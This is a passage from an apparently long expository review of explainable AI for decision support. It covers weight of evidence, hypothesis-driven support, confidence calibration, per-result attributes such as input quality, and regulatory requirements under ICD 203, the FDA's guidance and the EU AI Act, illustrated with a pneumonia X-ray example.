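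Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing several hypotheses probably takes more mental effort than accepting or rejecting one recommendation. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when someone has time to explore. When he asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But people who prefer Prudence in principle may not do the extra work, and in experiments Miller cites, people least liked the designs that best prevented overreliance.

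Withholding a recommendation can also deprive a doctor of useful information. A doctor who sees a list of findings has to combine them, and a well-calibrated system may do this better. Miller's proposal does not forbid recommendations altogether, so a system could, for example, show its probabilities after the doctor has examined the evidence.

### Weight of evidence

To combine findings, a doctor needs to know how strongly each one counts. The *weight of evidence* of a finding is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

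weight = ln (probability of the finding with pneumonia ÷ probability of the finding without pneumonia)

A positive weight supports pneumonia, a negative one counts against it, and a weight of zero means that the finding is equally common either way. Suppose these figures describe patients like the one in the X-ray example:

| Finding | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Likelihood ratio | Weight |
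|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch on the film | 60% | 10% | 6 | +1.79 |
| Fever | 75% | 30% | 2.5 | +0.92 |
| Normal white cell count | 35% | 50% | 0.7 | −0.36 |

Suppose also that 30% of such patients have pneumonia. This is the prior probability, and the prior odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying the prior odds by the three ratios gives the posterior odds:

(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 6 × 2.5 × 0.7 = 4.5

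Odds of 4.5 to 1 mean a probability of 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or 82%, which is the confidence the system reported. Adding the weights to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the same answer. From the weights, the doctor can see that the patch matters most and that the normal count only slightly weakens the case.

An explanation that leaves out the prior misleads in the same way as a feature attribution that leaves out its starting value. If only 5% of such patients had pneumonia, the same findings would give a probability of 36%.

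Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the findings are conditionally independent given the diagnosis. Among patients with pneumonia, a normal white cell count must be equally likely with or without a fever, and the same must hold among patients who do not have pneumonia. Suppose the system also counts chills, with a ratio of 2.5, but patients have chills exactly when they have a fever. Chills then add no information, yet multiplying by their ratio counts the fever twice and raises the probability from 82% to 92%.

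A weight also depends on the alternative being considered. "Without pneumonia" covers everyone from healthy patients to those with heart failure. Suppose one in ten of these patients has heart failure, and that the patch appears in 55% of patients with heart failure but in only 5% of the others. Overall, 10% of patients without pneumonia have the patch, as in the table. The patch is strong evidence for pneumonia over no pneumonia, but it is almost as common with heart failure (55%) as with pneumonia (60%). A doctor choosing between pneumonia and heart failure needs the weight for that comparison.

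### Experiments on hypothesis-driven support

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested Miller's proposal with weights of evidence. They asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high, and to say how likely each option was. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and people in different groups saw different help from an AI model:

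- *Recommendation*: the model's answer and the evidence for and against it.
- *Hidden answer*: the same evidence without the answer.
- *All hypotheses*: the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, without the model's answer.

The model was right on six houses and wrong on six.

| | Recommendation | Hidden answer | All hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right model answers | 82% | 59% | 76% |
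| Agreed with wrong model answers | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

People shown evidence for all the hypotheses agreed with the model 22 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 8 points for people given a recommendation. The evidence group also had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups, though the differences were small. The time people took did not differ significantly between groups.

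People in two of the groups never saw the model's answer, so their agreement with it does not show that they relied on a recommendation. A better model would also change the balance of errors. If the model had been right on 90% of the houses and people had still agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates, the recommendation group would have judged at least 74% of the prices correctly and the all-hypotheses group at most 73%. Hypothesis-driven support seems most promising where the system is often wrong or where following its mistakes is especially harmful.

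In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices on the same task. People who saw evidence for every hypothesis more often mentioned using the evidence than the other groups did. They also noticed when two price levels had similar support, which a single recommendation did not show. People who saw evidence without knowing which answer it was for often ignored it and relied on the features of the house.

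Complete evidence could still mislead people. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the price was high. The evidence may have been a fair summary of what such houses usually sell for, and this house may have been an exception, but people couldn't tell that from the display.

Although the times were equal, people may have worked harder with this approach, and the researchers did not measure effort. The task was also small, with three hypotheses and six features making 18 weights. Seven diagnoses and 20 findings would make 140. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that evaluative AI demands more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations.

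A newer experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), suggests that the benefits are not assured. It compared no AI help with four designs, ranging from a plain recommendation to evidence without a recommendation. The 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a text, and the study measured how well they could detect a theme separately from how readily they reported one. Recommendation-driven and hypothesis-driven help led to the same performance but different biases.

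Adding weights may not be the best way to combine evidence. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes using computational argumentation, a family of formal methods for deciding which claims to accept when arguments support or attack each other. Users could then contest a particular argument, and several models could debate the same hypotheses. This research agenda still needs to be tested with users.

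### From a linear model to claims and premises

Weights and coefficients mean little to many users, so Berman developed a way to turn a model's calculations into short arguments. Each argument has a claim, for example that a patient has a good chance of being satisfied with spinal surgery, and can have two kinds of premise. A *datum* is a fact about the case, such as the patient's relatively mild back pain. A *warrant* is a general pattern that connects the fact to the claim, in this case that the model associates milder back pain with a higher chance of satisfaction. People usually leave one premise unstated and expect listeners to fill it in.

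The method works for generalised linear models, which add up the effects of separate inputs and then convert the total into a prediction. To find which facts support a claim, it compares the patient with a reference, such as the average patient:

contribution = coefficient × (patient's value − reference value)

Suppose the coefficient for back pain is negative, the patient's pain is 4 on a ten-point scale and the average is 6. The contribution is positive, so the system lists "relatively mild back pain" as a reason to expect a good result. Compared with an ideal patient whose pain is 1, the same patient has "relatively severe back pain", which the system lists as a reason to expect a worse result. The prediction is the same in both cases, so users need to know what the patient is being compared with.

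Berman proves that users who fill in the missing premise will not be misled about the model. If mild pain counts in favour of surgery, the coefficient for pain must be negative, so less pain always raises the prediction. This is not guaranteed in a more complex model, where feature attribution might show that mild pain raised one patient's prediction even though mild pain lowers the prediction for other patients.

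The guarantee covers only the model, whose associations may not hold in the world. If two inputs are closely related, such as the severity and the duration of pain, a linear model can give one of them a coefficient with the wrong sign. Berman therefore prefers "the model associates milder pain with satisfaction" to "patients with milder pain are more satisfied". The models for satisfaction and pain relief also discriminated only moderately, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.69, so a user could understand every premise and still have fairly weak grounds for the prediction.

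Some premises can also suggest the wrong action. The most common reason for a favourable prediction was treatment at a private clinic, while treatment at a university hospital could count against a patient. If university hospitals receive more difficult cases, a patient would not necessarily do better by moving to a private clinic.

Berman tested a prototype with four orthopaedic surgeons, one of whom was a research collaborator. Three attended a workshop and one sent comments by email. The prototype showed the average patient's chance of a good result, the facts that raised or lowered that chance for the particular patient, and, on request, the general patterns. One surgeon wrote an explanation for an imaginary patient that correctly reflected the prototype's reasons, including long-lasting back pain and other illnesses. Another asked whether the effect of age was really linear. A later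 analysis found a slight curve, with satisfaction highest at about age 35.

The surgeon's question shows how a stated warrant can help an expert find a doubtful assumption. But two surgeons were unsure how to tell patients that the predictions came from past data. One of them suggested referring to patients who had given similar answers, which is not how a linear model works. The workshop had few participants and did not measure their decisions, so it could show that surgeons can understand such arguments, but not that they would rely on the predictions more appropriately.

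### Evidence that persuades without informing

True and relevant evidence can still mislead if it is shown selectively. Suppose the prior probability of pneumonia is again 30%, and the patient has ten independent findings. Five have a likelihood ratio of 2 and five have a ratio of 0.5, so they cancel out and the probability stays at 30%. If the system shows only the five supporting findings, a doctor who combines them correctly will arrive at 93%. The doctor can't detect the problem by reading carefully, because every finding shown is accurate. The system would have to show the findings on both sides, or at least state how many it left out and their combined effect.

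We can treat a citation as evidence in the same way. If a system attaches a citation to every answer, having one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help a reader judge whether the answer is right. A citation becomes informative when someone reads the cited page, or when the system reliably omits citations it can't support. Yet participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment trusted even random citations that they hadn't checked.

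Designers can test for this by showing some users irrelevant evidence in the same format as the real evidence, as researchers did with the random heat maps for hotel reviews. If both raise users' agreement with the AI equally, the increase comes from the format rather than the content of the evidence. Designers should run this test only on cases where a mistake can do no harm.

Giving both sides equal space can also mislead. Suppose one finding has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of pneumonia and three others each have a ratio of 0.9, which is weak evidence against it. A doctor who only counts the findings sees one for pneumonia and three against, but together they raise its probability from 30% to 65%. Berman's prototype reduces this risk by drawing each reason in proportion to its effect.

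## Stating the attributes of a result

Attributes are facts that affect how much weight a result deserves, and a doctor usually can't infer them from the confidence figure or the evidence. For example, a finding deserves less weight if it comes from a blurred film, an old blood test or another patient's file. A confidence of 82% means less if the system has often been wrong about similar patients.

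### The main attributes

| Attribute | Example for the X-ray system | What the doctor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the inputs | The film cuts off the base of the left lung | Take another film |
| Origin of the inputs | The film came from another hospital's archive | Check that it shows the right patient |
| Age of the inputs | The blood count dates from before the fever | Repeat the blood test |
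| Missing data | The system had no earlier film for comparison | Look for one |
| Resemblance to the training data | Few training films came from portable machines | Ask a radiologist |
| Record on similar cases | Later tests confirmed only 61% of such reports | Believe the report less |
| Intended use | The system is for adults, and the patient is 15 | Set the report aside |

An attribute can also make a result more credible. In the weight-of-evidence example, a white patch, a fever and a normal white cell count together gave an 82% chance of pneumonia. If the laboratory ran the count before the patient fell ill, the count is hardly evidence against pneumonia now, and leaving it out raises the chance to 87%.

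Missing data can cause the same error, because some software fills gaps with typical values. If nobody had tested the patient's blood and the system assumed a normal count, it would report 82% as though a test had come back normal. A gap can also be informative, for example if doctors tend to skip the test for patients who look well.

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, argue that users need to know when a case is unlike the training data. In military coalitions, analysts may have to use a partner's AI system that they have never practised with, and have no time to learn where it fails. In one imagined scenario, a system that identifies enemy vehicles is shown a vehicle in a new camouflage pattern. An explanation of its answer could be meaningless, because the image is unlike anything in the training data. The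 analyst would know not to trust the answer if the system warned of high epistemic uncertainty. Tomsett and colleagues expect such warnings to help radiologists too, since hospitals' patients differ from those in the training data.

A system can still be right about unfamiliar cases, and one trained on films from fixed machines might read portable ones well. Resemblance to the training data is therefore most useful when a system is new. Once a hospital knows how accurately the system reads portable films, that accuracy is a better guide.

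A doctor who uses the system outside its intended purpose may have no accuracy figure to adjust. If the developers tested the system only on adults, nobody knows how often it is right about 15-year-olds. Under NIST's principle of knowledge limits, the system should then hold back its answer or flag it as unreliable.

### When the average hides a weak group

Suppose a hospital follows up 1,000 pneumonia reports to which the system gave 82% confidence:

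| | Reports | Confirmed by later tests | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable machine | 200 | 122 | 61% |
| Fixed machine | 800 | 698 | 87% |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |

The confidence is calibrated overall, but the report for the patient whose film came from a portable machine has a 39% chance of being wrong, more than twice the 18% that the display implies. Expected calibration error would not reveal the problem, because all 1,000 reports have the same confidence.

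A doctor who sees "82%, portable machine" can infer that the report deserves less confidence, but not how much less. A better solution is to calibrate confidence separately for the two kinds of film and show 61% for this patient. This also avoids the loss of trust that a warning caused in Li and colleagues' second experiment. But if the display shows 61% and still warns about portable films, the doctor may lower their confidence again for the same reason. The display could prevent this by stating that the 61% already accounts for the machine.

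The type of machine may still matter for what the doctor does next. If the patient can be moved, a film from a fixed machine might resolve the uncertainty. But the counts do not show that the machine caused the errors. Patients too ill to leave bed may more often have heart failure, which can leave a similar patch, and a sharper film might not distinguish the two. The 61% is a fair estimate for this patient either way, but whether to advise repeating the film depends on why the errors occur.

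The counts also depend on how the hospital confirms a diagnosis. If it did further tests only when doctors doubted the report, the count would miss many correct reports and the share confirmed would be too low. Anyone who sees the 61% should be able to find out which patients it covers, when the hospital treated them and what counted as confirmation.

Not every attribute affects the decision. If the doctor would start antibiotics at any probability above 50%, then 61% and 82% lead to the same treatment, but with a threshold of 70%, only 82% leads to antibiotics. Designers can use such thresholds to decide which attributes to show beside the result and which to leave for users who want more detail.

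### How narrow a group to choose

The patient with the portable film might also be over 85 and have heart failure. Each added detail makes the comparison group more like the patient but leaves fewer past cases for estimating a rate. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

Suppose that ten of the 200 reports on portable films concerned patients over 85 with heart failure, and that later tests confirmed four of those ten reports. The confirmation rate is 40%, but two more confirmed reports would have made it 60%. A 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the count, is 17% to 69%. For all 200 reports, it is 54% to 67%.

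Developers don't have to choose between the two groups. They can combine the rates, giving the narrow group more weight as its record grows:

estimate = (confirmed in narrow group + k × rate in wider group) ÷ (cases in narrow group + k)

Here k is the number of cases the wider group's rate counts as. With k = 20, the estimate for the ten patients is (4 + 20 × 0.61) ÷ 30, or 54%. If the record later grew to 200 such patients with 80 confirmed, the estimate would be 42%. Developers can set k by checking how much narrow groups have really differed in past data. The more they differ, the smaller k should be.

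Searching for weak groups can produce false alarms. If developers compare 40 groups that don't really differ from the rest, about two will appear to differ at the usual 5% significance level. A difference is more believable if developers had a reason to suspect it beforehand, as with portable machines, and if it appears again in new cases.

A patient can also belong to several groups with different rates, and a doctor cannot easily combine 61% for portable films with, say, 75% for people over 85. *Multicalibration* adjusts confidence to match accuracy within each of many overlapping groups, so the doctor sees a single figure. That figure may still be wrong for a combination of groups that the developers did not include, such as people over 85 with portable films.

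### Telling people why a system fails

Information about a system's weaknesses can make people trust it more. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with advice from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

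Explaining why an aid makes mistakes helps when the aid is reliable, because people no longer reject it after a few visible mistakes, but the same explanation works as an excuse for an unreliable aid. A note that portable films are harder to read could lead a doctor to excuse the system's mistakes, since it gives a reason for them but not their frequency. "Later tests confirmed 122 of 200 such reports" is harder to take as an excuse, although Dzindolet and colleagues' results do not show whether people would respond to it differently.

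### General information and facts about one result

Dzindolet and colleagues explained the aid's weaknesses in general. Much other research on what to tell operators about automation is called *transparency* research. An influential framework, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, ranks information in three levels: the lowest covers the system's current actions and plans, the middle covers its reasoning, and the top covers its predictions and their uncertainty.

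This order suits someone supervising a robot, who must first know what the robot is doing. It suits doctors less well, because they can use the uncertainty of a diagnosis without knowing how the system reached it. The levels also complicate experiments, because if each display adds a level to the ones below, researchers can measure the effect of showing uncertainty only on people who have already seen the system's reasons.

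Giving reasons alone may have little effect. In one experiment, people looked for hostile ships while an aid highlighted the ship it rated most likely to be hostile. Half also saw a statement of why the aid had chosen that ship. People often followed the aid, which made them faster and more accurate, but the statement had little effect on any aspect of their performance. Such a statement is closer to a causal explanation than to an attribute. A meta-analysis that averaged the effects of transparency across reasons, forecasts and uncertainty would not help a designer decide whether to show an attribute such as the age of a blood test.

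Researchers have also asked users what they want to know. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 lay people and had them choose and sort cards showing 12 forms of explanation for four tasks in health, safety, finance and education. Eight forms used features, examples or rules, and the other four gave supplementary information about the input, the output, the dataset and the system's performance. Jin and colleagues describe this supplementary information as necessary and found that users' requirements varied with their purpose, such as calibrating trust, detecting bias or resolving a disagreement with the AI. They also recount earlier work by Lim and Dey, who collected people's questions about systems that respond to their surroundings. People asked about inputs, outputs and certainty as well as reasons.

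The dataset and performance cards cover two attributes, the training data and the track record, but they describe the whole system rather than an individual result. Users who ask for this information may not make better decisions with it.

Few experiments have tested attributes that change from one result to the next. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) came closer than most to doing so. In a simulated military task, 115 people looked for targets with advice from an imperfect aid. The experiment varied the aid's expertise (expert or novice), its confidence and the quality of the images. Expertise is general information about the aid, whereas image quality bears on the individual result. But varying image quality does not show whether a note about poor quality helps people who can already see the image, which designers need to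 know.

A hospital could test this on films with known diagnoses by giving four groups of doctors different displays:

- 82% confidence on every film
- 82%, with a note on films from portable machines
- 82%, with the note and the count of 122 confirmed out of 200
- separately calibrated confidence, 61% for portable machines and 87% for fixed ones

Doctors who accepted every report on the 200 portable films would follow 78 wrong ones. A useful display would lower that number without making doctors reject many of the 122 correct reports. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the count adds anything to the note.

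### What intelligence analysts must state

American intelligence agencies have rules about the attributes of their human analysts' judgements. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was among several that stated levels of confidence without explaining them. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require in 2004 that agencies evaluate how well their analysts express uncertainty. A directive, ICD 203, put the requirement into practice in 2007.

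Under the later version of the directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, analysts should describe what affects the quality of their sources, including accuracy, completeness, age and possible bias or deception. They should explain what causes uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge, and how it affects the judgement. Where appropriate, they should identify what new information would make them more or less certain.

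The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Its "likelihood" corresponds to the confidence of an AI output, while its "confidence" depends largely on attributes. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. They must express likelihood in terms from a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%.

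In this style, the X-ray report might read: "Pneumonia is very likely. Confidence in this judgement is low because the film came from a portable machine." But if the hospital knows that the rate for portable films is 61%, the first sentence should read "Pneumonia is likely." A separate statement about the basis is most useful when nobody can quantify the weakness, for example when the film is the first from a new machine.

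CREST, a British centre for security research, recommends that explanations of AI for intelligence analysts include relevant causes and features, suit the audience, be interactive and, where necessary, help people act. Its recommendations don't include stating the age or quality of the data, which American analysts should describe in their own reports.

### The FDA's guidance for clinical software

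American law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for this exemption. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. To meet this condition, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that the software or its labelling state:

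- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have
- how the developers built and tested it, in plain language, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely

The output for each patient should also include relevant unknowns, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up for a patient with lung disease based on daily step counts. Its output includes the date of the measurements and limitations, such as days without data.

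The pneumonia system could not qualify for the exemption however well it explained its reports, because software that analyses medical images remains a device. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the review condition, because professionals are unlikely to have time to examine the basis for its advice. The FDA adds that people are more likely to rely too much on automated suggestions in urgent situations.

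A doctor who must decide within minutes whether to start antibiotics can't be expected to read a long list of attributes. The FDA recommends showing the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. For the portable film, the 61% could appear with the report, along with a link to the training data and test results.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the current text of a similar rule in the EU's AI Act. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data.

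The lower accuracy on portable films would belong in these instructions, but a doctor reading a film at night may never open them. Article 13 also requires systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. It does not specifically require attributes to appear beside each result.

| | ICD 203 | FDA guidance | AI Act, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of inputs or sources | In each report | Requirements in the software or labelling, faults in the output | Specifications in the instructions |
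| Age of inputs or sources | In each report | In examples | Not mentioned |
| Missing information | In each report | In the output | Not mentioned |
| Performance for particular groups | Not mentioned | In the software or labelling | In the instructions |
| Intended use | Not mentioned | In the software or labelling | In the instructions |
| Probability that the judgement is right | In each report | Not mentioned | Overall accuracy only |

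Article 13 does not apply yet. Under an amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as decisions about jobs and public benefits. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Commission may limit the Act's requirements for some of these products if the existing laws protect people at least as well.

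EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rule that the requirements apply to a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a separate right for people significantly affected by a decision that an organisation bases on most kinds of Annex III system. They can ask for an explanation, which must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could help an applicant whose claim for sickness benefit has failed, but the article does not mention how likely the system was to be right or how it had performed on similar claims.

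The July 2026 law did not postpone Article 86, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and it is unclear how far applicants can use the right before then.

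## Epistemic and causal explanations compared

Most experiments compare one kind of explanation with no explanation. To learn whether epistemic or causal explanations work better, researchers have to try both on the same task, and few have done so.

### Confidence against feature attributions

The most direct comparison is the income-prediction study by Zhang and colleagues. Participants judged each person's income from eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. Each fact had a number from 0 to 10 beside it, showing how many people in ten with that characteristic earned more than $50,000 a year. These numbers gave people who knew little about incomes some of the background knowledge an expert would have.

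The first experiment divided 72 people into eight groups of nine. The groups differed in whether participants saw the model's confidence, whether they saw its prediction or had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing it, and whether the model knew the marital status of the person being judged. Confidence was shown as a count, such as the model being right on 9 out of 10 similar people, and the researchers had checked that it was well calibrated. Each participant judged 40 cases, eight from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

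Without confidence figures, people switched to the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Showing these figures made people switch much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. The same happened when people had to decide whether to delegate to the model without seeing its answer. Showing confidence therefore improved trust calibration, but final accuracy did not rise.

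The second experiment replaced confidence with a feature attribution. Nine new people saw a bar chart of SHAP values showing which facts made a high income more or less likely. Zhang and colleagues compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment who had used the same model, one with confidence figures and one with only the prediction. People with the bar chart switched no more often than people with only the prediction (p = 0.66), and how often they switched did not vary with the model's confidence. People with confidence figures switched significantly more often than either of the other groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, though it tended to be lower with the bar chart.

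Users could in theory have worked out the model's confidence by adding up the bars, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that people instead checked whether the longest bars made sense. In two low-confidence examples from the paper, the model predicted a high income mainly because of marital status, a sensible reason that would often appear in confident predictions too.

With nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from attributions. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often their final answers agreed with the model's, a less strict measure of trust than switching. The researchers recruited the bar-chart group separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to the displays. The experiment is reasonable evidence that confidence figures affect case-by-case trust more than attributions do, but weak evidence that attributions have no effect.

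### Why better-calibrated trust did not raise accuracy

Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to people and the model finding the same cases hard. Participants' own answers were right 65% of the time and the model's 75%, and the model was more accurate in every confidence band.

When there are only two possible answers and the person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. So if the model is more accurate than the person within a confidence band, it is right in more than half of their disagreements in that band. Someone who knew only the model's confidence would therefore have done best to switch to the model's answer every time they disagreed, even when that confidence was 55%.

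A user can gain from a low confidence figure only by having information that the model lacks. The researchers tried to give participants this advantage by hiding marital status from one version of the model, and told them that they had this extra information. But the model's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83% without it, so it was worth little. A doctor who has examined the patient and seen the blood test may have a much larger advantage over software that analyses only the film.

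### Explanations that raise acceptance of all advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on three datasets with an AI system about as accurate as the participants. They chose such a system because earlier studies had found that explanations helped only when the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the two together. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

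Lai and Tan's hotel-review study shows how such an effect can look like an improvement. According to Zhang and colleagues, the AI in that study was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%. Explanations again raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but accuracy went up. If the AI's errors were independent of people's errors, the AI would be right in about 87% of disagreements, so 100 extra indiscriminate switches to the AI's answer would gain 87 right answers and lose 13. If the person and the AI were equally accurate, the same switches would gain 50 and lose 50.

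An increase in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an explanation helps people judge individual outputs, unless the AI and its users are about equally accurate. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found that AI predictions tended to improve people's accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding explanations improved it further. People could tell to some extent when the AI was right, and explanations did not significantly change this ability.

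### Do users need reasons, counterfactuals and confidence?

Dorsch and Moll offer a theory of why some explanations work better than others. They suggest treating a decision-support system as an "epistemic quasi-partner", which contributes expert knowledge as a human partner would but can't bear a partner's social responsibility. In their example, two hikers, one who knows the terrain and one who knows the navigation software, disagree at a crossroads. Before changing course, the first hiker needs to know the other's reasons, how the advice would change in different circumstances, and how confident the other is.

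For the X-ray system, the weights of evidence given earlier would produce a message such as "Pneumonia, 82%, because of the white patch and the fever. Without the patch, 25%." The last part is a counterfactual about confidence, and it is causal because it describes how the system would behave. If the system is calibrated with and without a patch, the doctor can also use it to see how much of the case for pneumonia rests on the patch. A radiologist who thinks the patch is the shadow of a fold of skin would then know that pneumonia is unlikely.

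The best support for this part of the theory is a 2022 experiment by Le and colleagues, which Dorsch and Moll describe. People predicting incomes saw counterfactuals, for example that changing "married" to "divorced" would sharply reduce the model's confidence. They were more accurate and switched to the model's answer more often than people who saw no explanation. Graphs worked slightly better than text. But a comparison with no explanation doesn't show whether the counterfactuals added anything beyond a plain confidence figure, and more switching doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

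For confidence, Dorsch and Moll rely mainly on the study by Zhang and colleagues. They think the confidence figures worked partly because they were presented in a sentence, as a human reason would be. Zhang and colleagues tested no other format, so their study can't support this. Dorsch and Moll also cite a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which people overrelied on confidence when it appeared alone, but not when the display also compared their accuracy with the AI's or showed confidence only after they had given their own answer. Dorsch and Moll conclude that designers should accompany confidence with further explanations or delay it. But neither remedy in the experiment involved the model's reasons. The accuracy comparison is closer to an attribute, and the delay adds no content.

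Reasons are the hardest part to test. A feature attribution gives the model's reasons in some sense, yet attributions did not help in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Dorsch and Moll reply that the bar charts were "epistemically opaque": users could not readily see what the bars implied about whether to believe the prediction. Two studies they review fit this account:

- Chen and colleagues (2023) had people think aloud while predicting incomes. Feature charts led people to anchor on the model's prediction, but examples of similar people did not, and participants reasoned carefully from the examples.
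- Weerts and colleagues (2019) found that people took a chart as support for the prediction if it seemed intuitive, and as a sign of doubt if it did not.

Similar cases are evidence, so the first result favours epistemic content over causal content on the same task. The second result shows how an attribution can change trust for a poor reason, since an intuitive chart can accompany a wrong prediction. But in the study by Weerts and colleagues, showing confidence improved accuracy no more than the charts did. Dorsch and Moll attribute this to poor calibration.

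Researchers need a test for opacity that is separate from whether the explanation works. If they call an explanation opaque only after it has failed, no experiment could count against the theory. They could instead ask users what an explanation implies about the chance that the output is right, and then measure how much those users rely on the output.

The theory also leaves out attributes. Dorsch and Moll reject the view that users mainly need to know where a system makes mistakes, partly because people trust their cars without knowing what conditions would stop the engine from starting. This shows that people can trust a machine without such knowledge, but it doesn't show that their trust would be well calibrated. A doctor who doesn't know that only 61% of reports on portable films are right may mistakenly trust the system. Dorsch and Moll accept that their approach works only when the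 system can give reliable confidence scores and its predictions can be explained in human terms. None of the experiments they review tested all three parts together against each part alone.

### Pictures of a model's uncertainty

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) compares two epistemic displays, although its title suggests a comparison of explanations. In the study, 196 people chose between models that read handwritten digits. Everyone saw accuracy figures for two models. One scored 99% in testing and 80% in validation, while the other scored 95% and 90%. People trusted the second significantly more, which was correct because the first had probably memorised its data.

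About half the participants also saw pictures of two further models' uncertainty. A map of the whole dataset (the global explanation) showed how many images each model was uncertain about, and individual digits labelled "certain" or "uncertain" (the local explanation) showed whether that uncertainty was reasonable. These participants trusted the model with less frequent and more reasonable uncertainty more than the other model, by about half a standard deviation. But they were no more satisfied with the pictures than the other group was with plain accuracy figures, and they did not trust the pictures more.

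Because participants judged whole models, the study can't show whether uncertainty displays help people decide which individual results to believe. It also didn't compare these displays with feature attribution. Of 85 people who said what they based their judgement on, 36 named the number of certain or uncertain points and 29 named the labels on individual digits. Relying on the number of points is risky, because an overconfident model would have few uncertain points and would look like the better model.

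### Evidence and confidence in a quiz

Where a system gives written explanations, the useful comparison may be between evidence and confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 matches. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI agents with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and an AI answer picked at random would have been right 59% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with the 78% they would have scored by always picking a correct AI answer when there was one.

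Gor and colleagues report that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. They do not make clear whether this is a relative increase of 12% or an increase of 12 percentage points, and they give no counts or statistical test for the result. If teams would otherwise have abandoned half of their wrong answers, a relative increase of 12% would raise that share to 56%, while an increase of 12 percentage points would raise it to 62%.

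One of the researchers also watched recordings of the matches and noted how teams chose when they revised an answer. The table covers 307 such choices in which the AI agents had not agreed on an answer and at least one available answer was right. The counts follow from the percentages that Gor and colleagues report.

| Basis of the choice | Choices | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Team's own knowledge | 231 | 91% |
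| AI explanation | 30 | 83% |
| No clear basis | 22 | 50% |
| AI agent's reputation | 13 | 69% |
| AI confidence | 11 | 55% |

Explanations seem to have been a better guide than confidence, with 25 right out of 30 compared with six out of 11, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Confidence was also at a disadvantage because the agents calculated it in different ways. When a question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Calibrating all the agents on the same set of questions might have made their figures comparable.

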